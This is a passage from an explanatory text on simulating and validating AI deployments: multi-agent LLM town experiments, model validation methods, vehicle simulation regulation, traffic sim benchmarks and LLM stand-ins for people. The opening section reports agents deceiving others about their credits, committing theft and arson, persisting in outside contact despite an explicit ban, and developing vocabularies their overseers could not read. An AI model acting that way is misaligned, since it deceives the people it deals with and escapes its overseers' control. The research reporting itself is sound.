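Some researchers instead put LLM agents into a rich environment and see what happens. Emergence AI, a New York startup, did this on a large scale in 2026. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the first experiment, published in May. Ten agents with roles such as engineer or conflict mediator lived for 15 days in a town with more than 40 places, real New York weather and live news. They had lasting memories and over 120 tools, and could change the town's rules if 70% of voters agreed. Agents who ran out of energy died. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception,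 but the agents had tools for stealing, punching and setting fire to buildings.

The experiment had five towns. Four each used a different language model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The crime counts for the single-model towns come from Emergence AI's web page about the experiment, *Emergence World*, and the other figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
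|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 |

The web page gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, without explaining the difference.

Which town looks safest depends on what is measured. The GPT-5-mini town would rank second safest by number of crimes, although all its agents died within seven days because they failed to do what they needed to survive. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions, nearly all by agents who begged for credits and said they had none when the town's ledger showed they did. Akkil and colleagues could check these claims because they had logged every action. They first had a language model search the logs for deception, but it was unreliable. Of its 28 reports from the mixed town, they confirmed 12, rejected seven and could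 not check nine. Some of the rejected reports were about agents who had truthfully accused others of theft.

The company highlights that Claude agents, peaceful on their own, turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The evidence for this is thin, because the two Claude agents there committed three violations in 8,168 actions, and one agent committed all three. The Grok agents changed much more, and in the opposite direction. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one.

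Emergence AI's second experiment, published in September, used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in seven single-model towns and one mixed town. Emergence AI also injected faults. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes three planned attacks: from day 4, fraudulent messages offering free credits; on day 10, a false notice that human lawmakers were planning to shut the town down; and on day 13, a search tool that exposed the agents' private diaries.

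Inc. Russia (2026), a business magazine, reports that most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21, with more than 850,000 model calls and almost 50 billion tokens in total. The Grok town died out on day 4. In the other seven, agents recognised the fraudulent messages and warned one another, but some kept using the harmful content or saved it in their memories as useful technical information. One tried the malicious link again about 46 hours after the attack had ended. Asking agents only whether the messages were dangerous would not have revealed this behaviour.

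The false notice set off something like a cascade. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini town passed a law to preserve its legacy, and it later abolished its central bank. In the DeepSeek town, some agents published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating.

Two other developments arose without a planned attack. Agents in the Claude town decided that they needed contact with people outside the simulation, divided up the work and received replies from four real people. They kept pursuing contact through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban. When the researchers cut off access, the agents took a vow of silence, and their messages to one another fell by about 81%. Agents also developed private vocabularies. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that the share of messages the researchers couldn't understand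 reached nearly 55% in the Gemini town and 50% in the GPT town, but almost always stayed below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral towns.

These observations show what can happen but not how often. Akkil and colleagues ran each of the May towns several times and found the same general outcome each time, but they report figures from only one run per town. In September each town ran only once, and the researchers warn against inferring frequencies. A failure seen in a single run probably happens in at least 5% of runs, but even this weak conclusion assumes that someone named the failure before the run. If there are 100 odd things that agents might do, each with a 5% chance per run, then a run contains five of them on average, and someone reading the logs will almost always find something remarkable to report.

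More runs would be expensive. An average September town used about 6 billion tokens, so even at a dollar per million tokens, 3,000 runs of one town would cost around $19 million. Ten runs would cost about $60,000 and would at least show which events recur. Replaying a run with a single change would also require switching off the live weather and news, which the platform allows.

Emergence AI has a commercial interest in the subject. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* says the company builds agents and orchestration systems for businesses. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, concludes from the towns that no safeguards within the models will be enough and that agents need a separate layer of formally verified safety software. None of the towns had such a layer, so they don't test his conclusion. The company has released the prompts and logs of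 the May experiment, so others can check its counts.

### Can a simulation reveal what nobody built into it?

Buildings burned in the towns because the designers had written an arson tool. The experiment could show whether agents would use the tool, but not that arson was possible. The same limit applies to every method in this section. If a retailer model ignores prices, no sweep, sample or learning algorithm will find a run in which the warehouse fills up. Critics can therefore argue that a simulation finds only what its makers already knew.

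People can know every part of a system without knowing what the parts do together. Schelling's rule is easy to understand, but the segregated blocks it produces are still a surprise, as is the damage that stop-loss orders did in Wang and Saxena's market. The robotaxi company also knew about the parts of the stoppages before the blackout. Since system-level failures arise from interaction, the main purpose of a search is to find surprising combinations of known parts, which people are bad at working out in their heads.

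This reply fails when a part or a link is missing, such as the improvised message board that supposedly isolated agents used in July 2026. Live LLM agents with general tools reduce this problem because they can combine tools in ways nobody listed. For example, the Claude agents who reached people outside their town used abilities the designers had provided for other purposes. But the agents' surroundings are still limited. A simulated bank can fail only in the ways its code allows, so it helps to connect the agents to an isolated copy of the real software instead.

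Real incidents give a rough measure of what the simulation is missing. After each one, the modeller can check whether any combination of the simulation's existing settings and faults would have produced it. If three of the last ten incidents needed a part or a link that the simulation lacked, the search may be unable to find a similar share of future failures, however many runs it includes.

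## How a model with written rules is validated

A search can find failures in a simulation, but it can't show that the simulation resembles the real system. Showing that takes verification, calibration and validation. Verification means checking that the program does what its designer intended. Calibration means setting the model's parameters so that its output matches data. Validation means checking that the model is accurate enough about the real system for its purpose. Verification and calibration aren't enough on their own, because a program can correctly implement a wrong theory, and a model based on a wrong theory can still match the data used to calibrate it.

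### Checking the blackout model

The queue model of the San Francisco blackout is simple enough to check by hand. Each of its 400 robotaxis reaches a dark signal once every 3 minutes of driving, some share of these encounters triggers a request for help, and 20 remote assistants can together answer 40 requests a minute.

Suppose the programmer forgets that a stopped car meets no new signals, so all 400 cars keep sending requests. When 20% of encounters trigger a request, the mistake has almost no visible effect: the program produces 26.7 requests a minute instead of 25.8, and about 13 cars are stopped either way. At 40%, the cars send 53 requests a minute and the backlog grows without end. After half an hour, there are more unanswered requests than cars.

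*Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) describes several checks that would expose this mistake. One is to try extreme settings. With no assistants on duty, the backlog should level off at 400 requests, but the faulty program's backlog keeps growing. A modeller can also follow a single car through the program step by step, or compare its results in simple cases with a formula such as Little's law.

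For calibration, suppose the operator has a log of a small outage in which the cars sent 25.8 requests a minute. The modeller assumes that each car meets a dark signal every 3 minutes, and adjusts the share of these encounters that trigger a request until the model produces the same rate, which happens at 20%. But a share of 40% would fit equally well if each car met a dark signal only every 6 minutes, because doubling both the interval and the share leaves the request rate unchanged. In a worse outage where every encounter triggered a request, the fleet would keep 57 assistants busy with a signal every 3 minutes, but only 31 with a signal every 6 minutes. Since the request log fits both versions, the modeller needs the cars' position records, which show how often each car reached a dark signal.

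Validation then compares the model with data that was not used to choose its settings. The operator could pick an outage in another district, work out from the map how often cars there would meet a dark signal, and predict the number of stopped cars before looking at the log.

### Operational validity

No model matches reality exactly, so the modeller has to decide how accurate the model needs to be. Sargent defines a model as operationally valid if its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose under all the conditions in which people will use it. He recommends setting the required accuracy before building the model or very early on. A modeller who sets it later may be tempted to accept whatever error the model turns out to have.

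The robotaxi operator might use the model to decide how many assistants to have on duty. For that, the model might need to predict the number of stopped cars to within five during outages in which 10–40% of encounters trigger a request.

It is easy to neglect the range of conditions under which a model is valid. For example, a faulty version of the model might leave out the limit on the number of assistants, so that every request gets an answer in 30 seconds. At a 20% share, it predicts 13 stopped cars, the same as the correct model. At 40%, it predicts 25, while the correct model predicts 100. Data from any number of small outages would appear to support the faulty version, even though it is badly wrong for large ones.

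Scarce data can also let an inaccurate model pass a statistical test. Suppose the operator has logs of four outages, and the real number of stopped cars was on average three higher than the model predicted, with a standard deviation of eight. The 95% confidence interval for the average error then runs from about −10 to +16 cars. It includes zero, so a standard test would not reject the model. But it also includes errors of 15 cars, three times the five that the operator can accept. With the same average and spread, the operator would need logs of about 65 outages to show that the average error is within that limit.

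Sargent calls the chance of rejecting a valid model the model builder's risk, and the chance of accepting an invalid one the model user's risk. In this example the user's risk is high, even though the model passed. Sargent considers it extremely important to keep the user's risk small.

Usually nobody can observe the real system before a deployment, and Sargent concludes that modellers then normally cannot have very high confidence in their model. They can still explore how the model behaves, ask experts whether its results are plausible, and compare those results with those of other models. They can also test parts of the model separately, for instance by measuring how long assistants take to answer requests.

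### Three old difficulties

These checks are harder with agent-based models than with most other models. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews criticisms that social scientists made of agent-based models long before any were built around language models. Different rules can produce the same overall pattern, a model with many adjustable settings can fit nearly any data, and other researchers often fail to reproduce the results.

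A different cause could have stopped the same number of cars during the blackout. Suppose the assistants had plenty of time, but an overloaded mobile network added four and a half minutes to every exchange. With a 20% share, 100 cars would be stopped, as many as in the 40% case with overloaded assistants. A modeller who compared only that number with the data could not tell the two explanations apart.

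The standard remedy is to match several patterns at once, which the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues named pattern-oriented modelling. Here, two more measurements are enough:

| | Overloaded assistants | Slow network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars stopped | 100 | 100 |
| Average stop | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Assistants busy | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

A 2005 article in *Science* by Grimm and colleagues describes a model of beech forests designed to reproduce both the mosaic of young and old patches and the forest's vertical layers. The model also gave roughly the right age structure for the canopy, which its makers had not used in building it. Patterns like these are most useful when they are unrelated. For example, Little's law relates the number of stopped cars, the request rate and the average length of a stop, so any two determine the third and the three count as only two patterns.

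Too many adjustable settings can make a wrong model look right. Larooij and Törnberg illustrate this with the mathematician John von Neumann's joke that four parameters were enough to fit an elephant. Suppose the modeller lets the share of encounters that trigger a request take a different value in each of the eleven hours from noon to 11 PM. Those eleven settings can reproduce the eleven hourly request counts almost perfectly, even if the cars follow quite different rules from those in the model.

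Testing on data that the modeller did not use for calibration guards against this, provided those data are different enough. Setting aside every tenth minute of the same outage is a weak test, because each minute closely resembles its neighbours. It is much better to set aside a whole outage, especially a larger one. The test also works only once, because a modeller who sees the result, changes the model and tries again has begun to use the test data for calibration.

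Larooij and Törnberg cite work which found that other researchers could almost never replicate agent-based models, and that some published findings resulted from software bugs. An independent rebuild can reveal such bugs, because two programmers who work from the same description are unlikely to make the same mistake. In 2003 Bruce Edmonds and David Hales reported rebuilding a published model of cooperation in two separate programs. When the two programs agreed, Edmonds and Hales could be fairly confident that a disagreement with the original was not their own error. The rebuild exposed weaknesses in the original model.

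Researchers can't rebuild a model from an incomplete description, so in 2006 Grimm and colleagues proposed a standard format, the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details). The overview covers the model's purpose, its agents and their states, and the order in which things happen. The design concepts include what agents can sense and where chance enters. The details cover the starting conditions, any outside data and the exact rules. In NetLogo's *Segregation*, for example, a turtle's happiness changes only after all the unhappy turtles have moved. The protocol has a place for this detail, which a loose summary would probably omit, but even a complete description can contain rules that aren't true.

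### Five kinds of validity

All of this assumes the modeller is measuring the right thing. Reid and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about measurement, list five kinds of validity for tests of multi-agent AI systems. The table gives examples for a robotaxi company that simulates a blackout before expanding to a new city.

| Kind | What to ask | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | The simulated signals go dark, but the mobile network never fails. |
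| Criterion | Do the results agree with a trusted measure or real outcomes? | The simulated number of requests did not match the number in past outages. |
| Construct | Does the measurement capture what matters? | The company counts stops of two minutes or more, so a car that blocks a fire engine for 100 seconds doesn't count. |
| External | Do the results carry over to other settings? | The assistants' answering times come from a drill that they knew about in advance. |
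| Consequential | What happens if people rely on a wrong result? | The company employs too few assistants, and ambulances wait behind stopped cars. |

Sargent's operational validity mostly concerns whether a model's output matches real outcomes across a range of settings. Construct validity is a separate concern, because a model can accurately predict a quantity that is the wrong one to measure. Reid and colleagues give the example of measuring coordination by counting messages in which agents express agreement. That count could be high even if the agents order stock that nobody will buy.

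More detail does not always improve external validity. Reid and colleagues point out that making a simulation more complex can make it resemble systems of its general kind more closely, but harder to calibrate to a particular deployment. If the blackout model included every street, it could show cars blocking one another, but the modeller would also need to know how human drivers in that city react to a blocked lane.

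### What a model can support

How much validation a model needs depends on what its makers claim for it. In 1993 Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation distinguished two uses of models. A predictive model, which he called "consolidative", combines established facts into a substitute for the real system. With an exploratory model, the modeller works out what would follow from many different sets of assumptions, because nobody knows which set is right. Most simulations of AI deployments that do not yet exist are exploratory, even when their output looks like a forecast.

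In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz went further, arguing in *Science* that it is impossible to verify or validate models of natural systems. By verification they meant proving a model true, not checking a program for mistakes. Natural systems are open, meaning that they depend on inputs that nobody fully knows. A model's errors can also cancel out, and different models can fit the same observations. Agreement with data therefore gives a model partial support but never proves it.

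City streets and markets are open in this sense too. Sargent's definition avoids part of the objection, because it requires a model only to be accurate enough for its purpose, not to be true. But the objection still applies when someone uses a model under conditions nobody has observed, which is often why people simulate rare failures.

The easiest claim to support is that a failure can happen. One run of a verified program that produces the failure is enough, if every step in the run could happen in reality. The blackout model supports this claim without any data on how often blackouts occur.

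To find out why a simulated failure happens, the modeller can remove the suspected cause and see whether the failure disappears. In the blackout model, hiring enough assistants clears the backlog, so a shortage of assistants causes it in the simulation. The shortage is enough to produce the backlog, but as Larooij and Törnberg note, other mechanisms may produce the same outcome. To explain the real event, the modeller also needs records that rule out other explanations, such as the slow network.

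To estimate how likely a failure is, the modeller needs to know how often the conditions for it occur. The assistants reach capacity when about 32% of encounters trigger a request. Suppose this share follows a bell curve across large outages, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the average is 25%, the assistants reach capacity in about one large outage in ten. If it is 30%, they reach it in more than one in three. An error of 5 percentage points in the average therefore changes the estimated probability by a factor of about four, even if every rule in the model is correct.

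A claim that a remedy works can be easier to support than an estimated probability, because the modeller only has to compare outcomes with and without the remedy. The claim still depends on what caused the failure. The next table shows how many cars would be stopped under each explanation of the blackout.

| Remedy | Overloaded assistants | Slow network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 30 assistants instead of 20 | 26 | 100 |
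| A notice that halves requests per encounter | 13 | 57 |
| Cars act alone after 60 seconds without an answer | roughly 60 | 25 |

Extra assistants work well under one explanation and achieve nothing under the other, while the notice and the time limit help under both. An operator who doesn't know the cause therefore has a reason to prefer the notice or the time limit. This is exploratory modelling in Bankes's sense, since it supports a decision without predicting what will happen.

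A model can also be wrong about how people respond to a remedy. For instance, assistants might take longer over each request when more colleagues are on duty. The best evidence would come from a trial in which the operator sends the notice in only a random selection of small outages. Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulation to an isolated test system, then to a limited pilot, and then to full deployment with monitoring. If one stage's results contradict the previous stage's, they recommend finding out why before going on.

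### How regulators judge a simulation

Vehicle regulators already have to decide whether to trust a manufacturer's simulations. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and they must keep monitoring the vehicles on the road. Their virtual testing tools must meet credibility criteria.

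The rules consist of a UN Regulation, numbered 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and a parallel global technical regulation. At the time, UN News expected them to enter into force about a month later. They do not automatically become law everywhere. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, countries that have signed the relevant agreement are expected to start incorporating the global technical regulation into national law. A country that decides it cannot must explain why.

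A 2022 European Union regulation, available in the EU's database of laws, EUR-Lex, sets its own credibility test. It defines verification and validation much as Sargent does, and calibration as adjusting a model's parameters so that it agrees better with a reference. A manufacturer must record where its data came from, show that the people who run the simulation are competent, and identify the settings that affect the results most. It must also compare simulated and real measurements and justify the difference it considers acceptable. If a model includes chance, the manufacturer must be able to repeat a run exactly, and a model with written rules can do this by using a fixed random seed.

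A good match with data is not enough to validate a simulation, according to guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. Real data are hard to get and cover only some of the conditions that matter, and no single accuracy threshold suits every kind of simulation. The guidance therefore includes scales adapted from NASA, most of which run from 0 to 4, for grading factors such as input data and verification. For the top grade on input data, a manufacturer must know all the data and be able to trace them to the real system. The blackout model would score near the bottom, because most of its numbers are assumptions.

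The JRC also ranks simulations by how much depends on them. At the lowest level, engineers use a simulation only to develop the system or become familiar with it, and the results do not count towards approval. At the next level, it helps them choose which critical situations to test. Above that, it replaces some physical tests, and at the highest level it replaces all of them. EU law does not allow a manufacturer to get approval through simulation alone. The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests that apply to the vehicle.

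Regulators have not settled how to quantify a simulation's credibility. They have discussed using the approach of Regulation 185 to let simulations replace physical tests under other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the open issues from a workshop on this.

These procedures also focus on the individual vehicle. EU tests must confirm that an automated vehicle does not disrupt traffic, for instance by stopping in its lane too often. But each test on the minimum list puts one automated vehicle in a situation such as a lane change, a roundabout or a blocked motorway exit. A simulator could reproduce all of these accurately and still fail to predict that hundreds of cars would request help at once. The authority may request other scenarios, so it could ask for a blackout with a whole fleet on the road.

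## When the simulated agent stands in for a person or another system

An AI deployment interacts with people and systems that its maker does not control. A robotaxi shares the road with human drivers, a pricing agent sells to customers, and a trading program competes with rivals' software. A simulation needs agents to represent all of these people and systems. The agents can follow written rules, as the human drivers did in the simulated Hungarian town, but modellers increasingly use stand-ins, which are learned agents that represent a person or another organisation's system.

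A stand-in must respond correctly to situations that the new system creates, and it may not do so even if it matches recorded behaviour well. Suppose a robotaxi company has recordings of its cars changing lanes, always with the next driver at least three seconds behind, and 95% of those drivers made room. Two models of human drivers fit these recordings equally well. In one, 95% of drivers make room whatever the gap. In the other, 95% make room if the gap is at least three seconds, but only 40% if it is shorter. If the company uses these models to test new software that moves into gaps of a second and a half, the first predicts that five drivers in every 100 lane changes won't make room, and the second predicts 60. The recordings contain no short gaps, so they can't be used to tell which model is right.

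*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement counterfactual validity under intervention and lists it, along with stability over long runs, among the requirements that earlier surveys of the field did not fully address.

A rival's software can be easier to simulate than a person, because the modeller may be able to use the same language model. But the rival's prompt and tools are still secret, and changing the prompt alone clearly affected prices in Fish and colleagues' simulated market. The modeller would therefore have to try several plausible prompts.

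### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

The easiest way to fill a simulated road is to replay a recording, with every car except the one under test following its recorded path. This fails once the car under test behaves differently from the original car it replaces. If it stops 30 metres earlier than the original did, a car that stopped 20 metres behind the original now drives straight through it. Replayed drivers therefore seem far too aggressive, while simple rule-based drivers give way too readily. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition that Waymo set up to encourage simulated drivers that fall between the two.

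Entrants receive a map and 1.1 seconds of real traffic. They have to simulate the next eight seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Because the traffic could have continued in many ways, they submit 32 futures for each scene. The organisers then compute a score:

1. They take nine measurements from the futures. Four describe movement (speed, acceleration and the same two for turning), three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and collisions), and two describe position on the map (distance to the road edge, and leaving the road).
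2. For each measurement, they make a histogram of the simulated values and read off the probability it gives to what really happened.
3. They average these probabilities over time, measurements and scenes, with collisions and road departures counting double.

For example, if a real car was travelling at 10 metres per second and a quarter of its simulated speeds were close to that, the speed score is about 0.25. If none were close, the score is almost zero. This scoring penalises a model that produces only the most likely future. One model scored 11% higher with 32 varied futures than with 32 copies of its best guess.

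In 2023, random movement scored 0.155 and the winning entry scored 0.645. Submitting 32 copies of the real recording scored only 0.722, because the scoring doesn't account for when each movement happened. This spreads the probability over all the speeds a car had during the eight seconds.

The scale has changed since then, so scores from different years are not comparable. On the 2024 version, the winning model from 2023 scores 0.730. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) used the 2024 version to compare the rule-based simulator SUMO with six learned models. The table shows SUMO and three of the learned models.

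| Simulator | Overall | Movement | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART (learned) | 0.751 | 0.445 | 0.805 | 0.857 |
| MVTE (learned, 2023 winner) | 0.730 | 0.450 | 0.771 | 0.838 |
| TrafficBots (learned) | 0.699 | 0.430 | 0.711 | 0.836 |
| SUMO (written rules) | 0.653 | 0.329 | 0.715 | 0.759 |

SUMO reaches 87% of SMART's score with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, compared with SMART's roughly eight million. Its main weakness is in how cars accelerate and turn, but it does slightly better than TrafficBots on how they interact. Liang had to add rules to keep parked cars still, because SUMO would otherwise have driven them down the road.

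By 2026 the learned models had improved a little. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report 0.763 for a version of SMART and 0.765 for CAT-K, a model refined by training on its own simulated traffic.

### What eight seconds of realism leaves out

Liang also ran three of the simulators for 60 seconds and measured how often vehicles collided or left the road:

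| Simulator | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots | 25.07% | 15.26% |
| SUMO | 0.47% | 0.73% |

TrafficBots had a higher realism score than SUMO, but its simulations broke down within a minute. A learned simulator uses each step's output as the next step's input, so a small error can produce a scene unlike anything in the training data, where the model makes larger errors. SMART avoided this in most scenes, though in one of them cars turning left failed to give way and several collided. Not all learned models are unstable, but the realism score covers only eight seconds, so it can't be used to identify the ones that are.

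Collision rates are only weak evidence of realism, since simulated cars that never moved would have a collision rate of zero. A minute is short compared with the San Francisco blackout, which lasted for hours. If 2% of the remaining vehicles left the road every minute, 70% would be gone within an hour. The Waymo recordings come from 20-second segments, so they can't show how long a driver will wait behind a stationary robotaxi before pulling into the oncoming lane.

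The competition does not test how simulated traffic responds to a new kind of car either. Entrants must model the Waymo car separately from the other traffic, so that different driving software could replace the Waymo model. But entrants supply both models, and Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with driving software that the entrants don't control. They also warn that the data include few collisions or near misses. Several entrants designed their models to avoid collisions, and one discarded simulated futures that contained them. If the car under test had caused the collision in a discarded future, leaving that future out would make the car look safer than it is.

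Wang and colleagues identify a flaw in the training data, which comes from the sensors of a single car. If a driver further ahead brakes for an obstacle that those sensors can't detect, the recording contains the braking but not the reason for it. A model trained on many of these recordings learns that cars sometimes stop for no reason. Training doesn't correct this because it matches the recordings, but in a simulation it causes unexplained stops and unsafe manoeuvres. To fix this, they trained a second model to rate each vehicle's possible next moves and used the ratings to steer the simulator. Collisions fell by 31% and traffic violations by 33%.

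The realism score is not very sensitive to such problems. SMART and CAT-K have almost the same score in this comparison, but their collision rates are 5.5% and 4.7%. A developer who needs to know how people respond to a new car therefore has to collect some new data. For the lane changes, the company could write down what each model predicts, then try a few shorter gaps on a test track with human drivers in the other cars.

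### How researchers have validated simulated people

Traffic researchers at least have an agreed measure of realism, which researchers who use language models to represent people mostly lack. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies, found by March 2025, in which LLM agents represented people and affected one another. Some studies simulated the spread of false news, and others simulated an epidemic or a small town.

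Of the 35 studies, 22 used only subjective validation as a main method, and 15 of those relied on it entirely. In some of the 22, experts, paid crowd workers or another language model judged whether the agents were believable. In others, the researchers pointed out a resemblance to a known social pattern. The other 13 studies had at least one objective main method, usually a comparison with human data. Most of the 35 studies relied on a single run, and none carried out the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg consider necessary.

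The objective comparisons often measured something hardly relevant to the study's question. For example, researchers may simulate a social network to find out how a new feed algorithm affects its users, then check whether the agents' posts resemble real posts in style, even though the algorithm's effect depends on who reacts to whom.

Larooij and Törnberg expect language models to worsen the old problems of agent-based modelling. These models are opaque and expensive to run, and they often exaggerate stereotypes when they play a member of a social group. An agent may also act on "memories" of events that never happened to it.

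Their main argument is about what makes a simulation trustworthy. Some agent-based models are trusted because they have been carefully compared with data. Others, like Schelling's, don't describe a real city but are useful because they are so simple that anyone can follow why the pattern appears. LLM agents are hard to compare with data and too complicated to follow, so it is not clear that either approach suits them. The review is better evidence of what researchers had done by early 2025 than of what is possible. Many of the studies were early experiments, and those that weren't validated might have passed if someone had tested them.

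### When a bullet list changes the result

Since then, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) have measured how fragile such simulations can be. Their paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, uses the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation. In each of ten rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

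Both players were LLM agents with the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest possible payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. With GPT-5.2, agents given the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents given the paragraph. Changing the format made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2, so someone who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format didn't matter.

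In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, an October follow-up, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.2's cooperation rate fell from 98.2% with the paragraph to 23.0% with the bullet list. The format changed the rate by an average of 27 percentage points when a GPT-5.2 agent played against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the other player's last move, and by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. The effect was probably larger between two agents because each reads the other's past moves, so one early defection can lead to many more. Interaction between agents also increased the effect in the Claude and Gemini models, but reduced it in DeepSeek. Testing a stand-in alone can therefore badly underestimate how much its prompt matters in the full simulation.

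The result depends on the researchers' judgement that the three versions mean the same thing. Their program also counted a reply as a defection if it was still unreadable after one retry, so a format that led to more unreadable replies would have looked less cooperative. Other choices mattered much less. For instance, showing GPT-5.2 agents their past moves as a table instead of a story usually changed cooperation by less than 10 points.

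Counting only how many posts and replies agents make can miss other effects of a prompt. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions about AI regulation posted messages and replied to one another for 15 rounds. When the researchers rewrote the bullet-list personas as prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same kind of action, such as a post or a reply, in 99.7% of the cases compared. But they replied to or reposted the same agent in only 55% of cases, and they contacted agents with different opinions more often, so the network of contacts became less divided by opinion.

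### Average people and rational traders

Simulated people can also be too alike. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) cites evidence that LLM agents vary less than they should. Too little variation can change a simulation's outcome even if the agents are right on average. In Granovetter's crowd of 100 people, one person riots unprompted, a second joins once one person is rioting, a third joins once two are, and so on until everyone riots. If a simulation replaces them with 100 copies of the average person, each waits for about 50 others to start, and nobody riots. But in a market, copies of the average investor might all sell at the same price and exaggerate a crash.

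LLM traders may also be more rational than people. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Henning and colleagues in which markets of LLM agents often looked too rational compared with experiments on people. A simulation with such traders could miss a bubble or a panic.

Li and colleagues tested whether LLM agents behave as theories of investor psychology predict. They simulated a year of trading with 32 agents, who chose every ten trading days between two styles, one based on price trends and the other on company accounts. Prompts gave half the agents each of four traits:

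- Loss aversion should make agents keep their style after a loss.
- Herding should draw them to the more popular style.
- Sensitivity to wealth should draw them to the more profitable style.
- Sensitivity to mispricing should draw them to company accounts when prices look wrong.

Loss aversion had the expected effect in all four language models tested. Herding and sensitivity to wealth each had a statistically significant effect in only one model, and sensitivity to mispricing had no significant effect in any. The two isolated significant results are doubtful because both had a p-value of 0.04, and if none of these three traits had any effect, 12 tests would produce at least one significant result 46% of the time. The nonsignificant results are also inconclusive, because comparing 16 agents with 16 others can easily miss a moderate effect. The study also compares the agents with theory, not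 with records of real investors.

LLM agents can also be more prone to herding than people. In one of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, agents on a simulated forum were more likely than people to follow an earlier like or dislike. Because the difference can go in either direction, a modeller can't correct for it with a general rule such as "add more herding". A model may also behave differently if it detects signs of a test.

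### Where simulated people do well

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argue that LLM simulations are already useful for pilot studies and exploration, and that their main problems, including bias and lack of diversity, are tractable. Some of the best evidence for the method comes from Luke Hewitt and colleagues, who in 2024 asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85.

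Joon Sung Park and colleagues went further in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) by simulating particular individuals. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave each transcript to an LLM agent, and had the agent answer a long social survey as that person. The agents' answers matched the people's own about 69% of the time. The people repeated only about 81% of their own answers two weeks later, so the agents were about 85% as accurate as people repeating themselves. Agents given only demographic details, such as age and sex, reached about 71% on the same scale. The interviews therefore removed about half of the error left by demographic details alone, which suggests that detailed information about real individuals is a good way to avoid average personas.

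This is strong evidence that LLM agents can predict how people answer questions, and how a message changes their answers on average. A robotaxi company could reasonably use them to find confusing sentences in a notice to passengers before testing it on real passengers. The agents did less well in economic games, where the corresponding figure was a correlation of 0.66. In both studies, the simulated people answered separately, without reacting to one another over time, so the results provide little evidence about how a crowd, a market or a traffic jam would behave. As with the LLM traders, errors that the agents share would not average out.

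### A protocol for using stand-ins

These findings suggest a practical way to use stand-ins. Suppose the retailer with the unsold consoles wants to use LLM customers to learn how demand responds to a price rise.

1. Replicate a known result. The shop changed the price of another product last year and knows how sales responded. It gives the simulated customers the same change and compares. Its own unpublished records are better for this than a famous experiment, which the language model has probably read about.
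2. Vary the presentation and the model. The shop rewrites the customer descriptions as prose, lists and tables, and repeats the runs with language models from several companies.
3. Compare with a rule-based baseline, such as a formula in which sales fall by 1.8% for each 1% rise in price. If the formula predicts last year's sales as well as the LLM customers do, the shop has no evidence that the language model adds anything.
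4. Limit the claim to what survives. If every version shows that a 250% price rise leaves most of the consoles unsold, but the number varies from 200 to 360, the shop can conclude that the danger is robust but that its size is uncertain.

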